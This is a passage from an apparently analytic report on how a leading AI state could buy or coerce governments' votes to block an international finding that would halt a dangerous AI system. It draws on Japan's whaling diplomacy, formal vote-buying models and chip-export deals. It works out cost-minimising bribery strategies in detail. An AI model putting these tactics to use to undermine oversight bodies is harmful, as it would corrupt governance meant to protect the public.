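A government could also exempt itself from the moratorium by lodging an objection within a fixed period, as Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did. Norway and Russia have never withdrawn their objections, so the moratorium does not bind them. Japan withdrew its objection in 1987 and 1988. According to earlier research cited in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015), the United States had pressed Japan to accept the moratorium by threatening to shut it out of American fishing grounds. Both sides of the whaling dispute therefore used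 side payments or threats. Japan went on catching whales under a clause that lets each government issue its own permits for scientific research.

### New members on both sides

Three years after it was founded in 1948, the IWC had ten members, all of which hunted whales commercially. Any government can join by giving written notice and paying a fairly modest fee. Many joined between 1976 and 1982, most of them wealthy countries with no whaling industry. Their votes helped bring in the moratorium, so the Commission's membership had already decided one major vote before Japan's recruiting drew much attention.

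From 1991 to 2006 the Commission's membership grew from 40 to 70. Landlocked Mongolia and Mali voted with Japan, while landlocked Switzerland and Luxembourg voted against it. Dippel repeats reports that British diplomats persuaded many countries to join the anti-whaling side, though not in exchange for aid. Some older members also changed sides. Saint Kitts and Nevis voted against Japan in 1992, stayed away for six years, and then voted with Japan from 1999. By 2005 Japan had the support of 25 members that received foreign aid, about 65% of all such members.

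Several of these countries received Japanese money for their fisheries. In 2006 the Japanese government answered a parliamentary question about such grants, and *Revealed* (McNeill, 2006) reported sums of £2.9 million for Saint Kitts and Nevis, £5.6 million for Nicaragua and £2.7 million for Palau. All three voted that June for the St Kitts and Nevis Declaration, which called for an eventual end to the moratorium and passed by 33 votes to 32. Japan had signed the grant to Saint Kitts and Nevis, the host of the 2006 meeting, just after the 2005 meeting. It also gave grants to Samoa and Algeria, which environmentalists believed it was trying to recruit.

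The declaration had no legal effect, but a reliable simple majority would have been useful in other ways. An article in the Australian publication Crikey predicted that Japan would use one to take control of the secretariat and introduce secret ballots. Japan proposed secret ballots at every annual meeting from 2001 to 2006.

Lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority. If the 32 governments that opposed the declaration had also voted against lifting the moratorium, Japan's side would have needed 96 yes votes, more than the Commission's entire membership. Dippel gives the required majority as two-thirds, but even that would have taken 64 yes votes. The high requirement protected the moratorium because its supporters had already met it in 1982, when two more no votes could have stopped them. A leading AI state facing a first threshold finding would, like Japan in 1982, need only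 a few votes to block it.

Recruiting members still helped Japan to block new restrictions. Proposals for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic had wide support but repeatedly fell short of the three-quarters majority they needed, according to the American campaign group the Animal Welfare Institute (AWI). The 2018 proposal failed despite a vote of 39 to 25 in favour. In 2011 Japan and its allies walked out before a vote on the sanctuary, leaving the meeting without a quorum, according to ECO (2012), a newsletter that environmental groups publish at the Commission's meetings.

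The 2006 majority did not last. By May 2007, Greenpeace's *Distribution of votes in IWC* (2007) counted 75 members, of which 38 favoured protecting whales and 31 did not. The other six were undecided, had no known position or could not vote. If any state can join a body, a payer that buys a majority there may lose it when the other side recruits more members.

### Whether Japan paid for votes or helped its friends

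Japanese officials denied buying votes. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), Masayuki Komatsu, one of Japan's delegates, pointed out that India opposed whaling but received 187 times as much Japanese aid as Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. But India had roughly 10,000 times as many people, so Saint Vincent received about 50 times as much aid per person. Small states usually get more aid per person, so this difference does not prove that Japan bought Saint Vincent's vote.

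The year before, by contrast, a Japanese official had said that Tokyo used the promise of aid to developing countries to win support for whaling, Karmiol (2001) reported. A Japanese academic called the remark "very honest but a little stupid".

Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, compared the votes of 26 developing countries from 1999 to 2004 with the aid they received from Japan. Countries that voted with Japan received significantly more aid, after allowing for their development needs and economic ties with Japan.

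In an article quoted by ECO, Jonathan Strand and John Tuman found that microstates in the IWC received more Japanese aid on average than either larger members or countries outside the Commission. They took this as support for the idea that Japan concentrates its aid on governments whose poor economies make them most open to an offer. They found no evidence that anti-whaling donors cut aid to microstates that sided with Japan.

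Both results could arise without vote buying if Japan has always been generous to certain friendly countries that also happen to support whaling. Dippel tried to rule this out by comparing each country with itself over time. The study covers aid from 1982 to 2006 and votes from 1991, and counts a country as voting with Japan in a given year if the two agreed on more than 75% of proposals. It also tracks aid from Britain, France and the United States, which almost always voted against Japan. A country that was becoming more active abroad might get more aid from all four donors, while one selling its vote to Japan should get more only from Japan.

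Dippel reran Miller and Dolsak's analysis and one from a 2009 draft by Strand and Tuman, controlling for lasting differences between recipients. The link between aid and votes was no longer statistically significant in either, but it remained significant in Dippel's own data. The table shows the estimated change in yearly aid per person around the time a country joined Japan's side, compared with more than five years earlier.

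| Year | Aid from Japan | Average aid from each of Britain, France and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before | $0 | −$9 |
| One year before | $0 | −$12 |
| Year of joining | +$6 | −$12 |
| One year after | +$9 | −$14 |
| Two years after | +$18 | −$18 |
| Later years | +$18 | −$19 |

Japanese aid per person did not rise until a country had joined, and the increase becomes statistically significant only a year later. This looks like a reward, perhaps promised in advance. The increase of $18 is more than twice the average Japanese aid per person across all recipients, but for a country of 50,000 people it comes to less than $1 million a year. It therefore costs very little to pay a small state, whose vote counts as much as a large state's.

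It is uncertain whether the three anti-whaling Western donors cut aid to punish countries for siding with Japan. Their aid was already falling years before recipients did so, and governments losing Western money may have gone looking for a new donor. When Dippel allowed for this earlier decline, the further fall after a country sided with Japan disappeared, although some of it remained in a narrower comparison of countries already in the Commission. The results therefore conflict less with Strand and Tuman's than they seem to.

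Dippel's evidence makes it unlikely that Japan was only giving long-standing friendly countries their usual aid. It is less clear that the aid changed votes, because a change of government could have affected both aid and votes, as with American aid. The link in timing is also weaker when Dippel measures aid in proportional terms instead of dollars per person, because Japanese aid had already roughly doubled five years before a country joined, although it rose much further afterwards. The results also depend heavily on a few Caribbean islands, including Dominica, Grenada and Saint Kitts.

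### Undercover offers and the payment of dues

In June 2010, shortly before the Commission met in Morocco, the London *Sunday Times* published an undercover investigation. Its reporters had posed as agents of a rich conservationist and offered aid to governments on Japan's side if they would vote against whaling. Officials from several of these governments were willing to discuss a deal. Some also described favours from Japan, including travel and spending money for delegates. Japan denied buying votes.

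The officials' willingness to bargain suggests that their governments did not feel strongly about whaling, but it does not show that Japan had made its aid conditional on their votes. Under this report's definition, cash or entertainment for a delegate would be bribery rather than vote buying. A blog post from the time, *The Japanese Prostitutes-for-Whaleburgers Programme*, compared the case to that of Nauru, a Pacific state that had in effect sold diplomatic recognition to China and Abkhazia for aid. Nauru was also an IWC member and voted with Japan in 2005 and 2006.

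Dues were a simpler way to influence the count, because members that have not paid cannot vote. At the 2005 meeting, several countries whose support Japan was relying on either stayed away or had not paid, according to a news agency report quoted in *This is a huge disaster*. The next year Togo's delegation arrived late with its $10,000 fee in cash. Conservationists suspected that Japan was paying the fees of its poorer allies, but McNeill notes that nobody had proved it.

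In 2011 the members agreed that they must pay their dues by bank transfer from an account belonging to the government or one of its institutions. This stops another country from paying a member's dues directly to the Commission, and stops delegates from paying in cash. A donor could still send the money to the member's treasury first, though the transfer would leave a record that auditors or journalists might find.

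### Japan's departure

By 2010 both sides had spent three years on a compromise. Under it, Norway and Japan would have cut their catches substantially, and for ten years the Commission would have accepted and supervised the whaling that remained. Morishita blames the compromise's failure on pressure from campaigners and the Australian press. The deal addressed whaling directly and needed no side payments, but anti-whaling governments would have had to explain to their voters why they were permitting any whaling.

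Japan made its last attempt in Brazil in September 2018. It proposed catch limits for some species and a change to the treaty that would let a simple majority alter quotas, according to AWI's *2018* (2018). The members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27, leaving Japan short of even a simple majority after years of recruiting.

The treaty lets a member leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan gave notice in December 2018, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Leaving also meant giving up its research whaling in the Antarctic. Wold, an American law professor, argues that Japan still has a legal duty to cooperate on whales through the Commission and cannot meet it by setting up a rival body.

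Japan could have left the International Whaling Commission much earlier, but Dippel cites research suggesting that trade sanctions and the loss of fishing rights would have made leaving expensive in the 1980s and early 1990s. By 2019 Japan's whaling industry was also small. It produced only about 1,000 tonnes of whale meat that year, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Shaming Fails*.

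A leading AI state that could not buy enough votes to prevent or lift a halt might leave in the same way, and it would have far more to gain. Leaving would be harder if the other members could cut off something it needed, such as chips or access to their markets. If the agreement copied the whaling treaty's right to object, the state could remain a member and keep its own system running while the finding bound everyone else.

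## What a blocking coalition costs

A government's reservation price is the smallest side payment for which it would sell its vote. Part of the price covers costs of the vote itself, such as criticism at home or retaliation by states on the other side, which the government bears whatever the result. The rest covers its loss if the payer gets the result it wants, and the government's own vote causes that loss only if it is pivotal. The price is therefore roughly

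r = c + πL,

where c is the cost of the vote itself, L is the government's loss if the finding fails, and π is the probability that its vote will be pivotal. A payer can lower the price by making governments expect that their votes will not matter. Much of the theory of vote buying is about how to do this.

### One payer and seven voters

Suppose seven governments vote on a threshold finding that needs four yes votes. The smallest blocking coalition has 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 members. The table gives invented prices in millions of dollars, assuming each government expects its vote to be pivotal (π = 1).

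| Voter | Criticism at home | Retaliation by other states | Loss if the finding fails | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 30 | 45 |
| E | 30 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| F | 40 | 50 | 60 | 150 |
| G | 200 | 0 | 100 | 300 |

A already intends to vote no, so the payer needs three more votes. The cheapest are those of B, C and D, which cost 20 + 35 + 45 = $100 million. Buying a fourth vote, from E, would raise the total to $180 million. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so multiplying the price of the cheapest vote by the number needed gives a figure that is much too low.

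The payer spends nothing on A, which needs no persuading, or on G, which is too expensive. Snyder's *On Buying Legislatures* (1991) found the same pattern in a model of lobbying, where the largest bribes go to legislators who slightly oppose the lobbyist's proposal. The pattern also fits Chen and Wu's finding that American imports from new Security Council members rose most for those at a moderate political distance from the United States.

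The $100 million figure depends on the payer knowing every price and being able to make final offers. Governments may bargain instead. If B, C and D realise that the payer's next choice is E, each can hold out for almost $80 million, and the total approaches $240 million.

### Paying only for a decisive vote

Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that a payer who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes may be able to control a committee at no cost. In an earlier version, Dal Bó (2004) gives the example of a property developer who wants to buy a green area from three neighbours. The sale needs two yes votes. Suppose it would leave each neighbour $30,000 worse off. The developer promises each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus $30,000 if that vote is pivotal.

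| Other neighbours voting yes | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No sale, $0 | No sale, +$0.01 |
| One | No sale, $0 | Sale with full compensation, +$0.01 |
| Both | Sale, −$30,000 | Sale, −$30,000 + $0.01 |

Voting yes is better by a penny in every row, so all three vote yes. None of them is then pivotal, and the developer pays three cents for a sale that costs the neighbours $90,000. Talking beforehand does not help them, because each would still gain a penny by breaking a promise to vote no.

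In the earlier example of coercive tendering, governments sold cheaply because each expected the others to sell. The developer does not need voters to expect this, because its promise of $30,000 covers the one case in which a voter's refusal would have stopped the sale. The method works in a committee of any size if the payer approaches at least one more voter than it needs. If it needs every vote, each one is pivotal and it must compensate every voter in full.

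Dal Bó's result rests on several assumptions:

- The voters believe the payer's promises.
- The payer can see how everyone voted, and so which votes were pivotal.
- The voters care about the result but not about how they themselves vote.
- The voters cannot make binding agreements with one another.

The first assumption is more demanding than the three-cent cost makes it seem. If one neighbour had voted no and the others yes, the developer would have owed about $60,000, as much as two votes would cost outright, and the neighbours have to believe that the developer could and would pay it. If a pivotal bribe works, the briber pays little, much as someone whose threat works does not have to carry it out.

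The price rises without the other assumptions. If the developer can pay only for a yes vote, whether or not it is pivotal, or only for the overall result, it must fully compensate two neighbours, which costs $60,000. If the neighbours could sign a contract fining anyone who voted yes, they could raise the price to as much as the developer's entire gain. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may partly serve this purpose.

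Committee members could also protect themselves by changing the rules after hearing the offers. Dal Bó considers a secret vote on whether to require unanimity for the sale, and finds that this possibility alone prevents the developer from controlling the decision at no cost. But if changing the rule also required unanimity, the developer could block the change by compensating a single neighbour.

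The assumption that voters do not care how they vote matters most for governments. In the seven-government example, the payer could approach B, C, D and E, cover what the vote itself costs each of them, and promise to cover the rest only if their votes proved pivotal. Five governments, including A, would then vote no when four are enough, so none would be pivotal. The payer would spend 10 + 15 + 15 + 40 = $80 million instead of $100 million, despite buying an extra vote. If none of them faced criticism or retaliation, pivotal bribes would reduce the cost from $60 million to almost nothing.

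The harm that a dangerous AI system might do to a country is part of L, the loss from the result. A government that greatly fears the system could therefore still sell its vote cheaply if it believed the finding would fail anyway. Its price includes criticism and retaliation whether or not it expects the finding to fail.

### Approaching governments one at a time

A payer can get a similar effect from ordinary payments by approaching governments one at a time. In Chen and Zápal's (2019) two-phase model, the members the payer approaches early are indispensable and receive full compensation, while those it approaches later are dispensable and receive almost nothing.

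Suppose a payer would gain $50 million from blocking a finding and needs the votes of two of three governments, each of which would lose $30 million if the finding failed. If the first government refuses, the payer would have to buy the other two votes for $60 million, which is more than it would gain, so it would give up. The first government can therefore demand the full $30 million it would lose.

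The second government is in a weaker position than the first. If it refuses, the payer will pay the third $30 million, because blocking the finding is still worth $50 million and the first payment is already spent. Refusing would not save the finding, so the second government accepts a token payment. The two votes cost about $30 million instead of $60 million.

This works only if the payer pays in advance. If it had promised the first government $30 million on success, a refusal by the second would bring the total bill to $60 million, and the payer would give up. Knowing this, the second government could also demand $30 million. Chen and Zápal find more generally that paying up front can let a payer win decisions it could not win with promises.

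The shrinking offers at the World Trade Organization's 2001 meeting in Doha looked somewhat similar. But the countries that received them differed in many other ways, so the order of the offers may not explain their size.

### When governments are unsure of each other

Governments rarely know exactly what a decision is worth to other governments. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a payer who can base payment on how a member votes, but not on whether that vote is decisive. Each member knows what it would lose if the payer won, but not what the others would lose. The payer wants to be certain of winning, even if the members coordinate on the response that suits them best.

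In their example, a committee of three decides by majority, and each member's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the payer approaches only two members, both know they are pivotal. Either might have a loss close to 1, so the payer has to offer each of them 1, for a total of 2.

Approaching all three is cheaper. Suppose members accept the payment if their loss is below some cutoff v. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two accepts, which has probability 2v(1 − v). The expected loss from accepting, for a member right at the cutoff, is therefore

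v × 2v(1 − v).

This is greatest at v = 2/3, where it equals 8/27. If the payer offers slightly more than 8/27, no cutoff below 1 can hold, because members just above it would also want to accept. So all three accept, and the total cost is about 8/9, less than half the cost of buying two votes.

More generally, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan involves payments to at least about 50% more members than the payer needs, or to all of them if the committee is too small for that. On a 35-member board where 18 no votes defeat a finding, the payer would approach at least 26. If losses are equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, it should approach everyone, and the cost as a multiple of that maximum is

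b × C(n, b) × (b/n)^b × (1 − b/n)^(n − b).

For n = 35 and b = 18, this comes to about 2.4. If no government could lose more than $100 million, the payer would spend about $241 million, or $6.9 million per member. Buying 18 votes with certainty at the maximum price would cost $1.8 billion.

A larger board gives less protection against vote buying than its size suggests, because each member's vote is less likely to decide the outcome. Doubling both the number of members and the number of votes needed to block less than doubles the cost of buying those votes.

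These savings disappear when governments don't know about the other offers, as Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) show in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of their work. A payer that claimed to have approached 26 governments could secretly approach only 18, each of which would then be pivotal. Governments that suspect this will demand the full price.

They illustrate the point with Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who tampered with a jury in 1962. Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered surprisingly little, and continued after one juror reported being approached. His openness may have helped him if the jurors believed that he had already bought the rest of the jury. The American campaign against the shipping framework in 2025 was also public and addressed to every government with a vote, so each could see that many others were under the same pressure.

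The savings also depend on uncertainty. If all three members were known to lose exactly 0.5, they could settle on an outcome where one accepts and two refuse, and the payer would again have to pay two of them in full. Diplomats usually have a fair idea of how others will vote, so $241 million is probably too low for a real board.

### When supporters of the finding also pay

A leading AI state might face a rival willing to pay for yes votes. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) analyses two payers who make offers one after the other. In the simplest case, n governments do not care how they vote or what the result is. Each takes the larger offer, and stays with the first payer if the offers are equal.

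Suppose the supporters of a finding pay first, and a blocker with a budget of W then responds. The blocker needs b votes and will look for the b cheapest. To be safe, the supporters must make every possible group of b governments cost at least W. They can do this by paying each of the n governments W/b, for a total of

nW/b.

No cheaper set of payments would work. On average, a group of b governments receives b/n of what the supporters spend. If the supporters spend less than nW/b in total, the average group costs less than W, so at least one group must cost less than W, and the blocker can buy it.

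Paying more governments than a decision needs can be cheaper for its supporters. Suppose a 35-member board needs 18 yes votes, the supporters pay m governments, and the blocker will spend up to W. The blocker can buy the unpaid governments for a token sum each, and then needs only m − 17 of the paid ones. The supporters must therefore pay each of the m governments W/(m − 17).

| Governments that supporters pay | Payment to each | Total cost |
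|---|---|---|
| 18 | W | 18W |
| 19 | W/2 | 9.5W |
| 20 | W/3 | 6.67W |
| 25 | W/8 | 3.13W |
| 30 | W/13 | 2.31W |
| 35 | W/18 | 1.94W |

If the supporters have only a bare majority, the blocker can break it by winning over one government, so they must protect every vote against the blocker's whole budget. Each additional government they pay forces the blocker to spread its money across more votes.

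Suppose instead that the blocker pays first and the supporters respond with a budget of W. The supporters need q yes votes, so the blocker must make every group of q governments cost at least W, which takes a total of nW/q. The table shows both cases for a board of 35.

| Yes votes needed | Smallest blocking coalition | Cost to supporters who pay first | Cost to a blocker who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
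| 18 | 18 | 1.94W | 1.94W |
| 24 | 12 | 2.92W | 1.46W |
| 35 | 1 | 35W | W |

Under a simple majority, the side that pays first needs almost twice the other side's budget. Requiring more yes votes helps the blocker whether it pays first or second. Under unanimity, supporters who paid first would need 35 times the blocker's budget, because the blocker could stop the decision by buying any single government's vote.

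In this model, only the winner pays anything. Supporters who cannot afford nW/b know that they will lose, so they offer nothing, and the blocker buys its votes with token payments. A finding could therefore fail because of the blocker's wealth without the blocker spending much of it, and records of aid and loans would show almost nothing unusual.

Most real governments have some preference, which changes how many votes a payer should buy. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) worked out when the first payer should buy a bare majority and when it should buy everyone, and showed that a condition Groseclose and Snyder had given for bare majorities was wrong. In their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the error and repaired the result by assuming that the winner leaves at least one member of its coalition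 unpaid. They also pointed out that Banks's results, too, suggest bare majorities should be rare. The correction does not affect the formulas above for indifferent governments.

*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) tested the theory in laboratory experiments. Louis-Sidois and Musolff cite an earlier version as evidence that payers buy more votes than they need.

### Votes of unequal value

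The formulas nW/b and nW/q apply when every vote counts the same. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008), in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*, extend the method to any voting rule. They calculate the hurdle factor, which is the multiple of the opponent's budget that the first payer needs when voters are indifferent.

For the UN Security Council, their answer is about 6.43. A blocker could defeat a resolution by winning over one permanent member or seven elected ones. Supporters who pay first must therefore offer each permanent member W and each elected member W/7, which makes

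5W + 10W/7 ≈ 6.43W.

Each elected member would receive about 2.2% of the money, more than ten times its share of power in Barry O'Neill's calculation, which gave it a 0.2% chance of being pivotal. Le Breton and Zaporozhets conclude that standard measures of voting power are a poor guide to what votes will cost.

The result is very different if the blocker pays first. It can ignore the elected members and needs to spend only W to secure one permanent member against the supporters' whole budget. Some permanent members would not sell a veto at any realistic price, and a blocker with its own veto does not need to pay anyone.

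When two bodies must both approve a decision, their hurdle factors add up. Suppose a threshold finding needed a simple majority on a 35-member board and then a Security Council resolution. Supporters who paid first would need about 1.94 + 6.43 = 8.37 times the blocker's budget.

Le Breton and Zaporozhets also allow for governments that care about the common good. They assume that what each side would pay reflects what its preferred result is worth to the world. Let h be the hurdle factor, and let A be the sum, over all the governments, of the payment each would need to accept one dollar of harm to the world. If every government still needs some payment to be safe from the blocker, the supporters win when their stake is at least

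(h + A) / (1 + A)

times the blocker's. If each of 35 governments would need five cents per dollar of harm, A is 1.75 and the ratio falls from 1.94 to 1.34. Even a weak concern for the common good would help the supporters considerably. But the assumption about what each side would pay is doubtful for AI, because many of the people a dangerous system could harm have no government rich enough to bid for them.

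### When both sides can keep bidding

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, the second payer has a large advantage because the first cannot reply. In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2004) remove this advantage by letting the two sides alternate offers until neither makes one that changes who would win. If voters are nearly indifferent and the two sides can buy votes outright, the side with the larger budget wins, so the supporters need slightly more than W instead of 1.94W.

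Voters' preferences also affect who wins. An extra dollar in one side's budget helps it about as much as two dollars of additional preference among the voters. A side that the voters dislike can therefore compensate with less money than their dislike amounts to in dollars.

How much the winner spends depends on the kind of offer. In one example, three voters slightly prefer side X, which has a budget of 90, to side Y, which has 30. If the sides can only buy votes outright, Y knows it would lose any money it spent, so it makes no offers and X pays nothing. If Y can promise to pay only if it wins, its promises cost nothing when it loses, so it can offer each voter 10. X must then pay 10 to two of them.

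Voting governments would gain from competing promises that depend on the result. For example, an AI state might promise cheap access to its systems if a finding failed, while its rival promised development aid if the finding passed. The rival would pay nothing if the finding failed, but its promise could still force the AI state to offer more.

### How well the models fit governments

Some of the assumptions fit international bodies well. A payer can usually find out how each government voted on the Security Council and the IAEA Board, and the same would be true of an AI body unless its founders decided to hide votes. States also deal with one another for decades, which gives them a reason to keep promises.

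Pivotal bribes are less realistic in other respects. A written promise to pay millions only if a vote proved decisive would be embarrassing if it leaked. The payer's legislature might also refuse to provide the money. Chile's trade agreement in 2003 and India's nuclear deal both depended on Congress. Dal Bó's result is best taken as a lower limit on the price. Ordinary offers to more governments than the payer needs are more plausible and have some of the same effect.

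The main difficulty is that governments do care how they themselves vote. In March 2003, once France had promised a veto, none of the six undecided governments could expect its vote to make the Iraq resolution pass. Under the formula r = c + πL, the price of a yes vote should have fallen to c. But c had to make up for the political damage of publicly supporting an unpopular war, and it was still too high for Chile and Mexico. In the 2025 shipping vote, by contrast, voting to adjourn did a government little harm at home, and many agreed to it.

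The political damage a government would suffer for voting no on a threshold finding could depend on how the public saw the dispute. If the public saw the system as dangerous, voting no would hurt a government even if it didn't expect its vote to change the result. If the dispute were about test scores that few people understood, the damage might be very small, particularly in countries with no AI industry. A payer would therefore do best to keep the question technical and to ask for abstentions or delay.

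Governments are also seldom indifferent, and many will have decided before anyone offers them money. Suppose 12 members of a 35-member board would vote for a finding whatever the blocker offered, and eight would vote against it whatever the supporters offered. The supporters then need six of the 15 swing members, and the blocker needs ten. Supporters who pay first must spend 15W/10 = 1.5W, and a blocker who pays first must spend 15W/6 = 2.5W. Either side can therefore gain a good deal by persuading governments before the bidding starts.

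It is unclear which side would pay last. The sponsors of a finding choose when to put it to a vote, so they might make the final offers. But a blocker can ask for an adjournment. Sponsors who lose can also usually try again later, so a blocker may have to pay for the same result several times. A model of repeated bidding is probably better for a long dispute, and Groseclose and Snyder's model is probably better for a single vote with a firm deadline.

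An AI state that pays to block a finding might have no rival paying for yes votes. If the finding concerned an American system, China would have a reason to pay for them. But if Chinese systems would soon cross the same threshold, both states might prefer the finding to fail, and no opponent would have comparable wealth. The remaining supporters would also have trouble raising money together, because each would gain from a halt whether or not it had contributed. The AI state, by contrast, would receive most of the benefit of blocking the finding and could decide alone how much to spend.

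Evidence from existing bodies gives only a rough idea of the sums. Joining Japan's side on whaling was worth less than $1 million a year in extra aid to a country of 50,000 people, while a typical elected member of the Security Council could expect about $16 million a year in extra aid from the United States. At those rates, ten swing votes would cost roughly $10 million to $160 million a year. These are averages for votes that were seldom decisive, so they probably reflect c more than L. Ten governments that each knew their votes would decide whether a dangerous system kept running could ask for much more.

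## Chips, computing power and data centres as payment

A state that leads in AI controls goods that other governments want and often cannot get elsewhere, so it could use them to win votes against a threshold finding. These goods include export licences, which allow foreign buyers to buy advanced AI chips, and cloud access, which lets customers rent computing power over the internet instead. Model access lets customers use a developer's AI system. Data-centre investment brings construction, power connections and chips to the receiving country.

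Governments already bargain with chips, computing power and data centres. None of the official documents and press reports discussed below links such a deal to a vote in an international body, so everything here about votes is inference.

### How AI goods compare with aid

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Good | Scarcity | Ease of withholding | Speed of withdrawal | Value to the receiving government |
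|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Low, since other donors can replace it | Moderate, since legislatures control much of it | Weeks to months | High for poor states, low for rich ones |
| Chip licences | High while chips are short | High, since officials need only delay approval | Days for new shipments, but delivered chips stay | High for states with data-centre plans |
| Cloud access | Moderate, since several companies sell it | Moderate, since companies must cooperate | Hours to days | Moderate, and higher where public services rely on it |
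| Model access | High only for the best models | Moderate, for the same reason | Hours to days | Uncertain, but probably growing |
| Data-centre investment | Moderate to high | High before construction, low afterwards | Slow once a centre is running | High, but spread over years |

American licence conditions for selling chips to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, suggest that chips are in short supply. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the sales may not divert chip-making capacity from American buyers.

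A shortage also makes it easier for a state to carry out a threat to refuse a licence, because its companies can sell the same chips to other waiting buyers. If chips are plentiful, those companies lose a sale with each refusal, and the government that was refused can probably find another supplier. Offers also cost the state little, because the recipient pays for the chips.

Unlike aid, a licence needs no money from a legislature. A state cannot easily take back chips it has delivered. But a large data centre usually needs several deliveries, so the state can delay the next one, much as the IMF can hold back an instalment of a loan.

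Data-centre investment involves far larger sums than the extra $16 million or so a year in American aid that came with a Security Council seat. Malaysia approved $92.1 billion of it between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). In the first half of 2026, data centres and cloud services made up nearly 44% of all the investment Malaysia approved.

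Unlike aid, however, most of the money spent on a data centre never reaches the government. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a centre, $7 billion of it on imported equipment, and the government collects 15% of the remaining $3 billion in tax. The government gets $450 million, which is less than a twentieth of what the company spends but still as much as 28 years of the extra aid.

### Chips for the Gulf states

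In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed an agreement on AI cooperation. On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department allowed the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, and moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries for exports in general, including military goods and satellites.

The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for help in the war. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the UAE's better status partly to its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It links the chips, however, to the 2025 agreement, which came before the war. Because the bureau announced both benefits together, other governments may well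 have concluded that helping Washington with one matter brings chips in return.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the conditions for this access. Two Emirati AI companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names G42 and Core42 as the Emirati companies that no longer need licences. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its own projects with investment in American AI infrastructure. Other Emirati companies still have to apply, and officials judge each case by American "national security and foreign policy interests".

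That standard is broad enough to cover a vote. A list of approved companies would also suit a vote buyer, because officials can add or remove companies one at a time and cite security as the reason.

The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, announced $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia in November 2025. That total does not show how much of the business involved AI chips.

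### American packages and Chinese alternatives

In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to sell complete American AI systems abroad, from hardware to applications, under the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The executive order behind the program aims partly to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to the International Trade Administration. The agency had received 78 applications by July, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

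American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The chosen consortia get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal. The State Department had already launched its own programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

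Officials could use a queue for reviews and financing to do favours. But Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the US AI exports programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Washington would then have little to bargain with, because a government has no reason to trade its vote for a data centre it expects to get regardless.

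China competes for some of the same customers. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that American and Chinese technology companies have both pledged to invest billions of dollars in the region. Chinese developers also publish open models, which anyone can download and run. These may earn China goodwill, but they are of little use for buying votes, because every government can have them however it votes and nobody can take back a downloaded copy.

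The United States also licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China itself between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). U.S. records describe these chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A congressional committee singled out four Chinese companies, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. If American officials can license sales despite that, security concerns need not stop them from approving chips for a government whose vote they want.

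### The export rule of November 2026

The current American export rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the Commerce Department filed it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the user belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. Exporters anywhere also need one if they know the chips will go into a data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

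The rule's official purpose is to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting the chips remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The department added the five countries because buyers there might divert chips illegally. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that the rule never explains why Brazil is among them, and suggests that the real reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém. A state seeking a vote could publicly cite a general reason like diversion to delay licences while discussing the vote in private.

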